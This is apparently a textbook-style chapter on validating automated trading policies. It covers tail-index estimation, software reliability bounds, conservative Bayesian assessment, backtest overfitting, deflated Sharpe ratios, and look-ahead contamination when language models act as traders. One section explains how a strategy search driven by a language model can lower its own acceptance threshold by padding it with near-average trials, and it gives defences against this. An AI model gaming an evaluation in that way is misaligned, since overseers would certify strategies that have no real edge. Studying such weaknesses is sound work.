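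A risk manager can use extreme value theory to estimate the chance of losses larger than any in the record. The theory assumes that large losses become rarer in a regular way as their size increases. For stock returns, analysts usually assume that the chance of a loss greater than *x* is roughly proportional to *x*^(−α) once *x* is large, where α is called the tail index. If α is 3, a loss greater than 2*x* is about one-eighth as likely as a loss greater than *x*. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more very large losses. In developed markets, estimates of α often lie between 2 and 4, according to *Where does the tail begin*.

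The standard way to estimate α is the Hill estimator. It divides each of the *k* largest losses by a threshold, the (*k*+1)th largest loss. The average of the logarithms of these ratios is an estimate of 1/α.

Suppose the threshold is a 3% fall and the five larger falls were 3.3%, 3.6%, 4.2%, 4.5% and 6%. The ratios are 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.5 and 2, their logarithms average 0.34, and the estimate of α is 2.9. A single day can change this estimate a good deal. If the worst fall had been 9% instead of 6%, the estimate would have been 2.4.

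With independent data, the standard error of the estimate is about α/√*k*. The worst 1% of the example policy's 2,520 days is 25 days, so an estimated tail index of 3 has a standard error of 3/√25 = 0.6. To get from the loss exceeded on 1% of days to the loss exceeded once in 20 years, or once in 5,040 days, the formula that Danielsson and de Vries give is

rare loss = 1% loss × (5,040/100)^(1/α)

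If α is 3, the multiplier is 50.4^(1/3), or 3.7. One standard error either way puts α between 2.4 and 3.6, and the multiplier between about 3.0 and 5.1. Two standard errors widen the multiplier's range to 2.5 to 8.8.

If the 1% loss is a 3% fall in the index, the central estimate of the once-in-20-years loss is an 11% fall, which would cost $16.6 million on a full position of 500 contracts. Within one standard error, the loss ranges from $13 million to $23 million. A bell curve fitted to the same 1% loss would multiply it by only 1.5 and give about $7 million, so the method is an improvement even though its estimate is imprecise.

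The uncertainty is greater for rarer events. With the same 3% threshold, a 20.5% fall like the one in 1987 should come once in about 127 years if α is 3, once in 40 years if it is 2.4, and once in 400 years if it is 3.6. All three values of α are within one standard error of the estimate.

Errors in the two directions also have different consequences. If the estimate of α is too low, the firm overstates the danger and gives up some profit by trading less than it could. If the estimate is too high, disasters look rarer than they are. *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation* (2026) shows how an error in α affects the estimated probability of an extreme event. If an event ten times the size of the threshold has a probability of 1 in 1,000, estimating α as 3.6 instead of 3 makes that probability appear to be about 1 in 4,000.

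Using more days in the estimate reduces the standard error but brings in ordinary losses, which may not follow the same pattern as extreme ones. *Conditional Extreme Market Risk Forecasting from Intraday Return Curves* (2026) uses the largest 7% of losses by convention and checks how much the results depend on that choice. Clustering makes the true uncertainty larger than α/√*k*, since 25 bad days from four crises are not 25 independent observations.

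The method works fairly well when the tail follows the assumed pattern and does not change. Danielsson and de Vries drew repeated samples of 2,000 observations from a known distribution and used each sample to predict the largest value expected among 6,000 observations. Their predictions averaged 12.3, with a standard error of 3.0, against a true value of 11.4.

It is harder to say whether the tail of the real market stays the same. Li and Peng studied 9,179 days of S&P 500 returns, from January 1990 to June 2026. Their estimates of α ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, but because extreme days cluster, they could not rule out that the true value had been constant. They could rule it out after adjusting the losses for changes in volatility. Even so, most of the change in extreme risk over time came from changes in overall volatility, and comparatively little came from changes in the shape of the tail.

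A larger problem is that these estimates cover only the market, but the policy's losses also depend on how it trades. Extrapolating from the policy's own worst days doesn't solve this, because it assumes that the policy will handle an 11% fall much as it handled 3% falls. The policy might instead double its position once the fall reaches 8%, where it has no data. Extreme value theory is most useful for questions that don't depend on the policy's behaviour, such as how much the firm would lose if the policy got stuck holding 500 contracts.

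### Littlewood and Strigini on testing alone

Engineers had to work out what a clean record proves long before trading firms did. Littlewood and Strigini wrote about computers that control aircraft, trains and power plants. The usual requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one.

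They asked what someone should believe about a program that has run for a time *T* without failing, if that person had no opinion about it beforehand. Under their way of representing such ignorance, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*T*/(*T* + *t*)

If *t* equals *T*, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000. To have the same chance of lasting another billion hours, it would first have to run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. For the example policy, ten clean years would give a 91% chance of a clean next year, 50% for the next ten years and 33% for the next twenty. Other ways of representing ignorance give somewhat different numbers, but none makes up for a record that is several orders of magnitude too short.

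Littlewood and Strigini then considered other kinds of evidence that a developer might offer, including a good track record. If a firm has built *n* similar systems and all of them succeeded, the chance that the next one will succeed is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again assuming no prior knowledge of the success rate. After five successful trading policies, the sixth would have a 6/7, or 86%, chance of success, and only if it is similar to the others.

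Another kind of evidence is a history of finding and fixing faults. In one command and control system, the developers needed almost twelve times as much testing to increase the average time between failures less than fourfold, because they found the frequent faults first. A fix can also introduce a new fault. This is a particular worry with a neural network, since retraining it to remove one failure can change all 73,000 parameters, and the old clean record then belongs to a different policy. In the researchers' view, combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not enough to support claims as strong as those made for aircraft.

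That conclusion has to be modified for trading. One failure in 20 years of trading is about one in 33,000 hours, roughly 30,000 times the rate the aircraft requirement allows. A fast simulator could run the policy for 33,000 hours in an afternoon. But the calculation is valid only if the test includes each kind of market about as often as it will occur in real use, and nobody knows those frequencies for the next 20 years.

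*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) makes this condition central to testing language models. The same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another because they ask it different things. The paper also revisits an old study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of these faults prevents one failure every 50 years, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents ten times as many. A desk that reports fixing a hundred crash scenarios has therefore not shown that its policy is reliable. But it cannot safely ignore the rare faults, because one that would have caused a failure once in 5,000 years in the old market might cause one every few years in a changed market.

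Aircraft makers avoid waiting for a billion hours partly by first seeking confidence in a smaller amount of flying. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes certifying a new aircraft with enough confidence for, say, six months of flights by a small fleet. Those flights then become evidence for the next six months, with more aircraft. A trading firm can also start small, but six calm months of trading would add no stress episodes to the four it already has.

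### Adding evidence from before the test

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes no prior knowledge of the failure rate, but a risk manager usually has some. Bayesian methods can use that knowledge. They start with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate before the test, and update it with the results. However, nobody can honestly supply a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the test produces no failures, the answer depends heavily on the probabilities they made up.

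*Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, require only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is below this target". They then search all the priors that agree with the statement for the one that leads to the least confidence after the test. With a clean record, the worst prior places the 90% exactly at the target and the other 10% just above the rate the assessor wants to rule out. If θ is the initial confidence, ε the target, *p* the rate to rule out and *n* the number of clean trials, the final confidence is at least

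θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

They applied this to self-driving cars. To claim with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, the ordinary calculation requires 275 million miles without a death. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million. One who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

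Suppose the risk manager wants to claim that the example policy fails less than once every 20 years, and the target is one failure every 200 years. The table shows the formula's results for three levels of initial confidence that the policy meets that target.

| Confidence before the test | Confidence after ten clean years | Clean years needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 114 |
| 50% | 61% | 65 |
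| 90% | 93% | 17 |

Someone who starts out 90% confident needs 17 clean years instead of 60, but ten clean years raise that person's confidence by only three percentage points. Nearly all of the resulting confidence comes from the prior, so the argument is only as strong as the evidence for the 90%.

In a car, that evidence could come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify by conventional methods. For a trading policy, it could come from simple code that blocks orders that would exceed the position limit, at least for failures that involve exceeding the limit. The code would provide little evidence about whether the policy sells too fast while staying within the limit.

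Some statisticians reject deliberate pessimism altogether. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", because using a cautious bound in a later decision can backfire. Zhao and colleagues share part of this worry, since they show that the worst prior for one question isn't the worst for another, and reusing it can make conclusions too optimistic. For instance, a risk manager who wants to know the chance that next year will be clean needs a separate calculation, which Salako and Muhammad (2025) provide in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*.

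Vague records can cause the same problem. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines logs that record a safety monitor's failures without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. Even cautious use of such logs could make the monitor look much safer than the evidence justified.

The formula also treats trials as independent. When Salako and Zhao allowed for some doubt about this, they found that a long clean record can eventually lower confidence. A good policy with a small daily chance of failing should fail eventually, while a fragile policy would never fail in an endless calm, so a longer clean run fits the second explanation better. Suppose the risk manager is 90% confident in the policy and assigns the other 10% to the possibility that it would fail in a crisis and no crisis has come.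 In their model, ten clean years would lower that confidence to 89.5%.

If the market has changed, the old record counts for even less. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car moving from winter to summer roads. Even for an assessor who was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous, 1,000 clean winter scenarios counted for only as much as about 120 clean summer ones.

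A trading policy usually faces the opposite change, from calm conditions to worse ones. Zhao and colleagues prove that if an assessor is 90% confident about the old conditions and at most 10% confident that the new ones are no more dangerous, the guaranteed level of confidence is zero, however long the old record is. Few risk managers would be even 10% confident that a market is no more dangerous during a crash than in the ten years before it.

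## Backtests and the selection of the best result

The example policy has not traded yet, so its ten-year record comes from a backtest. The desk trained many versions of the policy and is proposing the one with the best backtest. Errors in the simulation can make a backtest show profit the policy could never have earned, and picking the best of many results favours versions that were merely lucky. Lucky results are harder to spot than simulation errors because every backtest may be correct.

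### How a backtest runs

The backtest replays recorded order books one second at a time. In each simulated second, a program goes through five steps:

1. It gives the policy its 24 inputs as they stood at that moment, including the position that the policy has built up so far in the simulation.
2. It records the two orders that the policy sends.
3. It uses the trades that followed in the data to estimate whether anyone would have filled those orders.
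4. It updates the policy's position and cash, and subtracts fees.
5. It values the position at the new market price.

Each day's profits add up to one figure, and 2,520 such figures give an average, a standard deviation and a Sharpe ratio.

The third step involves guesswork. Suppose offers to buy 80 contracts are waiting at 5,999.75 and the policy joins the queue with an offer to buy ten more. If only 60 contracts then trade at that price, the policy buys none, but a simulator that ignores the queue fills its order as soon as any trade happens there. If each wrongly filled contract seems to earn the quarter-point gap between the best buying and selling prices, or $12.50, then 2,000 of them a day add $6.3 million a year to the backtest's profit. The replay also leaves out how other traders would have reacted to the policy's orders.

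A backtest can also be distorted by look-ahead, the use of information that was not available at the simulated date. A small mistake in the order of the steps can cause it, such as choosing a portfolio from today's closing prices and then counting today's return as profit. Chan and Lee (2026), in *QuantCortex*, a tool for auditing backtests, made this mistake on purpose. They tested four strategies on funds that track US industries and foreign countries, keeping the strategies' decisions fixed and changing only the timing. For a strategy that buys whatever has just fallen, the error lowered the average annual return by about seven percentage points, probably because it counted the falls that had prompted the strategy to buy as losses. Look-ahead can therefore go unnoticed in a backtest with mediocre results. Leaving out trading costs also changed the top-ranked strategy on the country funds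 from a simple rule that buys recent winners to a learned model.

Even correct decisions with correct timing can give different results in different software. Yin, Miki and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting*, ran 15 strategies through five backtest engines, the programs that simulate trades and costs, using 180 large US stocks from 2020 to 2024. The one strategy without trading costs gave the same result in all five. The engines' total returns differed by less than 0.5% for 12 of the strategies, and by up to 3.71% for one that replaced its whole portfolio every month. Each strategy's Sharpe ratio had the same sign in every engine. The paper estimates the largest difference at $37 million a year on a $1 billion portfolio. That looks much too high, because the 3.71% is a relative difference and the five total returns for that strategy were only about one percentage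 point apart after five years.

The faults that Yin and colleagues found while setting up the comparison are more worrying. One widely used engine, Backtrader, divides the commission rate by 100 unless the user changes a setting, and the resulting profit curve still looked plausible. Another stopped without an error message after 62 of 1,258 trading days. Running the policy through a second engine would probably expose faults of this size. But the strategies in the comparison traded at most once a day, at closing prices. Engines running the example policy would probably differ more, because they would also have to model each order's place in the queue.

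### Training, validation and held-out periods

Developers usually divide their data into three consecutive periods. They fit the network's parameters on the first, the training period, then compare different versions on the second, the validation period, and choose one. They use the third, the held-out period, only once, at the end, to check their choice. Suppose the desk used the first four years for training and the next four for validation, and held out the last two.

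Only the last 504 days of the clean record played no part in building or choosing the policy, so the rule of three now gives an upper bound of 3/504, or about 0.6%, on its daily failure rate. That is at most one failure every 168 trading days on average, instead of one every 840.

The training and validation periods can also overlap at the edges. If a model learns to predict prices five days ahead, the prices it learns to predict in the last five days of training fall in the validation period, so the developers will test it on prices it has already learned from. *Purging* removes those examples from the training data. Developers often leave a further gap after the boundary, because a market that was volatile on the last day of training will probably still be volatile on the next day. Purging removes only ten seconds of data at each boundary if the forecast is ten seconds ahead, but a month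 of data if it is a month ahead.

Keeping validation data carefully separate does not guarantee that a good result will hold on new data. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to read company news before the market opened and predict how each share would move. They used a prediction only if the period it covered ended inside the same stretch of data, dropped the first five trading days of each evaluation period, and set the 2026 prices aside until they had fixed their analysis. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.055 and 0.065 in two validation quarters, but 0.020 on the 2026 data, which is not clearly different from zero. They had also picked trading conditions with Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 in the validation quarters, and these failed on the 2026 data too.

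Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, doubt that held-out data are ever truly unseen. Experienced researchers already know roughly what markets did in the held-out period, and they may design their strategies accordingly. A short held-out period can also, by chance, make a bad strategy look good or a good one look bad. And if the result disappoints, the desk will be tempted to change the strategy and test it again on the same data, which then become validation data.

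### The best of 100 versions without skill

Over *T* years, the measured annual Sharpe ratio of a strategy with no skill varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√*T*, which is 0.5 for the four-year validation period. Suppose the desk tried 100 independent versions, none with any skill. Each version has a 2.3% chance of a Sharpe ratio above 1, but the chance that at least one of the 100 exceeds 1 is 1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 90%.

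Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this with an estimate of the best result that luck alone would produce:

SR₀ = σ × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N* × e))]

Here *N* is the number of trials, σ is the standard deviation of their Sharpe ratios, e is about 2.718 and γ is a constant of about 0.577. Φ⁻¹(*x*) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share *x* of outcomes below it. For 100 trials with a standard deviation of 0.5,

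SR₀ = 0.5 × (0.423 × 2.326 + 0.577 × 2.680) = 1.27

So the best of the 100 worthless versions should have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.27. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of trials.

| Versions tried | Best annual Sharpe ratio expected from luck |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 |

The deflated Sharpe ratio then measures how far the winner stands above this threshold, given the length of its record:

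DSR = Φ( (SR − SR₀) × √(*n* − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurtosis − 1)/4 × SR²) )

Here *n* is the number of daily returns, and SR and SR₀ are daily Sharpe ratios, the annual ratios divided by √252. Skew is negative when the most extreme returns are mostly losses. Kurtosis measures how common extreme days are, and is 3 for a normal distribution.

Suppose the desk's best version has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over the 1,008 validation days. If its returns follow a bell curve, its deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.68, which means that a version with a true Sharpe ratio equal to the threshold of 1.27 would score below 1.5 in 68% of such periods. The usual pass mark is 0.95, so the desk's version fails. If the desk had tried only this version, the threshold would have been zero and the deflated Sharpe ratio would have been above 0.99, an easy pass. As the best of 100 versions, it would need an annual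 Sharpe ratio of about 2.1 to pass.

The test is stricter than that pass mark suggests because it allows for luck twice, first in setting the threshold and again in judging the winner's result. If a hundred versions were all worthless, their best Sharpe ratio would reach 2.1 in only about one search in 700.

The correction depends on an accurate count of trials. If the desk tried 100 versions but reports only ten, the deflated Sharpe ratio of its winner rises from 0.68 to 0.92. For a learned policy, every training run with a different λ, network size or random starting point counts as a trial if someone used its result to choose between versions. Chan and Lee could not make the correction for a fund-trading strategy they audited, because its records of earlier attempts were incomplete.

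### The probability of backtest overfitting

The *probability of backtest overfitting* measures how often the version that looks best on some of the data turns out to be worse than the typical version on the rest. The usual procedure divides the data into 16 blocks. For the desk's 100 versions, it works like this:

1. Cut the four validation years into 16 blocks of 63 trading days, or about three months each.
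2. Pick eight blocks and find the version with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
3. Rank that version among all 100 on the other eight blocks.
4. Repeat this for all 12,870 ways of picking eight blocks out of 16.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of these splits in which the winner finishes in the lower half. The calculation converts each of the winner's ranks to ln(ω/(1 − ω)), where ω is roughly the share of versions that the winner beats, and counts the splits where this value is zero or below. If the winner beats 30% of the versions, the value is −0.85, so the split is counted.

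If no version has any skill, the winner should finish in the lower half about half the time. A result near 50% therefore means the desk might as well have picked a version at random. Bailey and colleagues point out that the method uses every block both for choosing and for checking, so it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a single period untouched. But it compares only the versions' ranks, so if 99 versions lose a lot of money and one reliably loses a little, the probability of overfitting is close to zero.

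### Strategies found by language models

A language model can propose and test a hundred strategies in about an hour, which makes the selection problem much worse. *What survives honest evaluation?* (Gençay, 2026) presents a system in which a model assembles strategies from a fixed menu of indicators and trading rules, and the software logs every attempt. The model could see results only for the earlier years of data.

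One set of searches used data on 453 large US stocks from 2017 to 2021, with 2022 to 2025 held out. Another used data on 39 exchange-traded funds holding shares, bonds, commodities and currencies from 2007 to 2016, with 2017 to 2025 held out. Each trade cost 0.01% in commission and 0.02% for the gap between buying and selling prices, plus a charge for market impact that grew with the square root of the trade's size. Borrowing shares to sell them cost 0.5% a year.

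On the stocks, the best strategy from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69 in the search years, against 1.15 for holding the stocks. After 102 trials the luck threshold was 1.21, which gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, below the pass mark. In the held-out years the strategy's Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. Its probability of overfitting had been only 1%, because it kept outranking the other strategies, most of which were losing money. The Sharpe ratio of the best strategy from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 0.44 in the search years to −0.33 in the held-out years.

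No strategy from either model passed the tests, but two passive investments did, so the tests do not reject everything. Over the nine held-out years of the fund data, a fund tracking the S&P 500 had a Sharpe ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.53), and an equal holding of all 39 funds had a ratio of 0.71 (0.07 to 1.46).

But part of the difference comes from the length of the record. In five shorter searches on the stocks, GPT-4.1 found strategies with held-out Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, about the same as the 0.60 from holding the stocks. With a standard error of about 0.5 over four years, none of these ratios is clearly above zero, so the fact that the five strategies were rejected is only weak evidence that they were worthless.

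Gençay calculates how long a record has to be. The t-statistic, which is the result divided by its standard error, is roughly the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years, and researchers usually want it to be about 2. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 therefore needs (2/0.6)², or about 11 years of fresh data, compared with four years for a ratio of 1 and 16 years for a ratio of 0.5. A well-known strategy of holding whatever has been rising made 55% over the nine held-out years, but its t-statistic was only 1.5. Profit alone is a poor guide, since a portfolio with random weights made 23% in the same years.

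Without fresh data, the wait is much longer. Suppose a strategy with a measured Sharpe ratio of 0.6 is the best of 100 that a desk tried, and their results vary as much as luck alone would produce. The strategy would need about 48 years of the data used to choose it to reach a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 7.5 years if the desk had tried nothing else.

Gençay also planted a strategy that used the next day's return as an input. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 in the search years and 51 in the held-out years, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was a perfect 1.00. The statistical tests could not catch it because the strategy had the next day's return in the held-out years too. Anyone would be suspicious of a Sharpe ratio of 35, but a subtler leak that raised the ratio from 0.5 to 2 would look like skill. The system protected against such leaks by excluding these inputs from the ones the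 model could use. For the example policy, the risk manager could ask for a similar safeguard, such as a record of when each of the 24 inputs became available.

### A threshold that the search can lower

The first study applied the correction after the search ended. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (Gençay, 2026) applied it during the search, so that the system accepted a strategy only if it beat the luck threshold calculated from all the trials so far. Of 37 searches with this rule, 36 ended with no certifiable discovery. The one strategy that passed had a held-out Sharpe ratio of 0.58, with a confidence interval of −0.29 to 1.54. All 16 searches without the rule reported a strategy. Every selected strategy in the study, with or without the rule, had a confidence interval that included zero.

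Putting the threshold inside the search creates a new weakness, because adding mediocre trials can lower the threshold. The threshold is the standard deviation of the trials' Sharpe ratios multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of trials. After 30 trials, one more with an exactly average result reduces the standard deviation by about 1.7% but raises the factor by less than 1%, so the threshold falls.

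Suppose a search has made 30 trials whose Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. The threshold is 1.04, so a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.9 fails. The model then generates 30 variations that all score exactly the average of the first 30. The standard deviation falls to 0.35, the threshold falls to 0.82, and the same strategy now passes, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

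One defence is to set a minimum for the standard deviation before the search starts. With a minimum of 0.45, the threshold in this example would end at 1.06. The other is to never let the threshold fall, which would keep it at 1.04. Gençay tested both by inserting 30 near-average trials into 12 recorded searches. The threshold typically fell by 0.18 without either defence and by 0.05 with the minimum. With the second defence, it did not fall.

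This matters even without deliberate cheating, because language models repeat themselves anyway. In most of the GPT-4.1 searches, more than 60% of the strategies had returns almost identical to those of an earlier one, and a hundred trials amounted to only six to eight independent ones. If only the independent trials were counted, near-copies would lower both parts of the threshold at once.

The study could not show how many good strategies such a rule rejects, because it contained no strategy known to be good. *On the Boundary of Admission Gates* (Zheng, 2026) addressed this with artificial data in which five of 40 strategies had a real edge. When the edge was fairly weak, picking the strategy with the best backtest gave a worthless one 24% of the time. A set of four checks, including the deflated Sharpe ratio, never accepted a worthless strategy, but it accepted a strategy in only 4.7%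 of runs. When the edge was very strong, both methods were always right.

Zheng also found that the checks can fail unnoticed. When they used total returns instead of returns relative to the market, market-wide swings hid the differences between strategies, and the checks rejected even strong strategies every time. A trading desk could easily have concluded that its strategies were bad. Another recent tool, MinervaScore, combines several such statistics into one grade and was calibrated on 359,062 backtests. Zheng reports that in a test on later market data, the grades had a correlation of only 0.013 with subsequent results.

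### What a profitable backtest leaves out

Suppose the example policy passes every check: two engines produce matching profits, the inputs contain no look-ahead, the desk counted its trials honestly, and the results look as good in the held-out years as in the validation years. The risk manager then has good reason to believe that the policy makes money in markets like those of the past ten years.

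These tests measure average profit against its usual variation, so a policy can pass them despite a disastrous loss. A policy that earns $40,000 on an average day, with a standard deviation of $160,000, has a Sharpe ratio of 4.0. Replacing one of its 2,520 days with the $7.5 million loss from a sudden 5% drop on a full position lowers the ratio to 2.7. That loss would wipe out three-quarters of the $10 million deposit behind the position. Yet the policy would still have a deflated Sharpe ratio of about 0.98, even if it were the best of 100 versions tested on all ten years.

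If the jump never happened in those ten years, the backtest shows a ratio of 4.0. By Gençay's arithmetic, three months of data are enough to establish a true ratio that high, and three months can easily pass without any stress.

Selecting the best result can favour the more dangerous versions. Suppose half of the 100 versions stop quoting when volatility triples and the other half continue. If none of the volatile days in the validation period ended in a crash, the versions that continued earned more, and the winner is probably one of them. Correcting for the number of trials does not remove this bias, because the extra profit was real. The desk has picked a version partly because it keeps trading in conditions where a crash could ruin the desk, and the backtest contains no crash from which to estimate the loss.

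## Testing language models as traders

The desk could hold out two years of data from the example policy because it chose all the data the network learned from. A language model has already been trained on a large part of the public web. If the desk backtests a language-model agent for the same futures contract on the same ten years, it can withhold prices and news from after each simulated day, but the model's parameters still reflect what people later wrote about that day. If the agent sells in February 2020, it may have analyzed the market well, or it may have been trained on thousands of articles about the crash that followed.

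A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Every day before the cutoff is effectively training data, however the desk divides its ten years. A model that remembers outcomes can pass every statistical test, like the planted strategy that used the next day's return, but in the model's case a list of the inputs won't reveal the leak. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 26.8% acknowledged look-ahead.

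Crises are probably the most contaminated periods, because journalists, economists and regulators have written far more about September 2008 than about an uneventful month in 2017, often with exact dates and prices. This is an inference from how models learn, not a measured result. If it is right, the agent's backtest is least reliable for crises, which are the periods the risk manager most needs to test.

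A bad result in a past crisis is more informative than a good one, because any effect of memory should help the agent. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) replayed the US share market of 2020 to six models. Their training cutoffs all fell after 2022, so they had probably read about that year's crash. With names and dates hidden, the agents had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked on 19 February, but only 14% when it bottomed out on 23 March. By the end of June, when prices had recovered most of their losses, the agents had raised their share holdings to only 42%.

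### How much memory inflates results

The cleanest measurement comes from models that differ mainly in how recent their training text is. Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve small language models from scratch, one for each year from 2013 to 2024, on text that web crawlers had collected by that year. They then asked the models whether each of 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024 was good, bad or neutral for the share price, and simulated a portfolio that bought the shares with good headlines and bet against those with bad ones.

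In the fair version, each model judged only the following year's headlines, so the 2018 model judged those of 2019. In the unfair version, the 2024 model judged the headlines of every year. This raised the Sharpe ratio from 3.20 to 3.65 and the average return by 40%, from 0.73 to 1.02. The paper gives no unit for the return, but per cent a day would fit its other figures.

Yan and colleagues also isolated the part of the 2024 model's judgements that differed from those of the earlier models. An increase of one standard deviation in this part was associated with a next-day return 0.264 percentage points higher, an effect more than ten times its standard error. The 2024 model scored only slightly higher than the 2013 model on standard language tests (41.8 against 39.4), which suggests that the effect is not simply due to better reading. The effect was not significant in ChronoGPT, another family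 of dated models, but those models predicted returns poorly anyway.

Larger models can probably memorize more. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after the model's training cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25 and was not clearly different from zero.

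Memory affects some tasks more than others. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) used 9,000 dated questions to estimate when each model's financial knowledge ends. They then had four models rank 30 shares and funds each month by expected return. For US assets, the correlation between the models' rankings and the ranking by actual returns fell by 0.33 after their knowledge ended, relative to an older model doing the same task. For Chinese assets it fell by 0.05, which could be due to chance.

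Forecasts of company earnings gave a different result again. GPT-5.6 Sol recalled quarterly earnings per share to within five cents or 10% in 87% of cases before its knowledge began to fade, and in 31% after it ran out. Yet when the models forecast earnings from company documents, their errors did not grow significantly more than the older model's. Because results differ between tasks, the risk manager can't correct for memory by taking a fixed percentage off every backtest.

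Future information can also enter a backtest through the news it uses. Wang tested a simple rule on 2026 data that bought a share for a day after good earnings news and bet against it after bad news. When the backtest matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the backtest withheld each headline until its publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. Much of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, which the first version had used to trade at that day's closing price. Kong and colleagues point out that checking dates isn't always enough, because web pages can change while keeping their original publication date.

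### Ways to keep the future out

Dated models are the most reliable remedy, but a risk manager can't use them to test the model the desk wants to trade with. The DatedGPT models have 1.3 billion parameters each, far fewer than leading commercial models, and each took about 2,000 hours of computing on a specialised chip. Much of the text used to train today's leading models is recent, so there may not be enough older text to train an equally capable model with an early cutoff. Even the oldest DatedGPT model has a 2013 cutoff, so its training text already covers the 2008 crisis.

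A second remedy leaves the model unchanged and corrects its answers. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every possible word a score, and higher scores make a word more likely. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, present a method called FinCAD that runs the model twice. One run includes the market data. The other leaves the data out and asks the model to recall what happened to that company around that date. The method then combines the scores:

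adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose the model can only buy or sell. Given the data, it scores "buy" at 2.0 and "sell" at 1.5, so it would buy 62% of the time. From memory alone, it scores "buy" at 3.0 and "sell" at 1.0. With α at 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 for "buy" and 1.75 for "sell", and the chance of buying drops to 44%. The method increases α on dates for which the model's recall is unusually confident. This is meant to preserve general beliefs, such as that Nvidia is a strong company.

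The test covered five large US companies. Trading Nvidia from 2010 to 2020, the model Qwen2.5-14B turned $100,000 into $1,089,000 without the correction and $237,000 with it. Across the five companies, the correction cut the final value by 45% on average. In 2025, after the model's training cutoff, the correction changed the final value by less than 2%. It also had less effect on less-covered companies, cutting the final value by 27% for one medium-sized company and 1% for one small one. This fits the idea that heavily covered events are the most contaminated, although it compares companies, not periods.

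The lower profits do not prove that the method removed only memory, because nobody knows what the model would have done without that memory. At a fixed strength, the correction lowered one model's score on a mathematics test by 21 percentage points. It also needs the raw word scores, which a firm that rents a model may not be able to get. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (Merchant and Levy, 2025) instead adjusts the scores with two small helper models, one trained on text the large model should forget and the other on text it should keep. This works less well if the helpers use a different answer format from the large model, because the adjustment then partly reflects formatting.

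Masking replaces names and dates with labels such as asset_0006 and day 41. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a model only a list of Chinese shares, without prices. The model traded and lost 0.16% when it saw the real identifiers, but kept all its money in cash when they were masked. To check whether models could see through the masking, the researchers gave ten of them the masked price data and asked them to identify the share and the date. The best model got both right in 1.5% of cases, even with five guesses at the share and a margin of seven trading days for the date.

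Masking would probably work less well for a crisis. A one-day fall of 20.5% in the S&P 500 can only be 19 October 1987, even if the date is changed. The desk could rescale the prices to disguise the fall, but the agent would then face a milder crash than the one the risk manager wanted to test.

Masking can also change how a model trades when there is no later knowledge to hide. In the FinCAD study, Li and colleagues ranked 11 models by their Sharpe ratios in 2010–2020 and again in 2025, after all the models' training cutoffs. The average rank correlation between the two periods was 0.78 with no remedy, 0.85 with FinCAD, 0.55 with masking, and 0.48 when they told the models not to use later knowledge. With only 11 models and one later year, these differences are weak evidence for FinCAD, but they don't support relying on an instruction.

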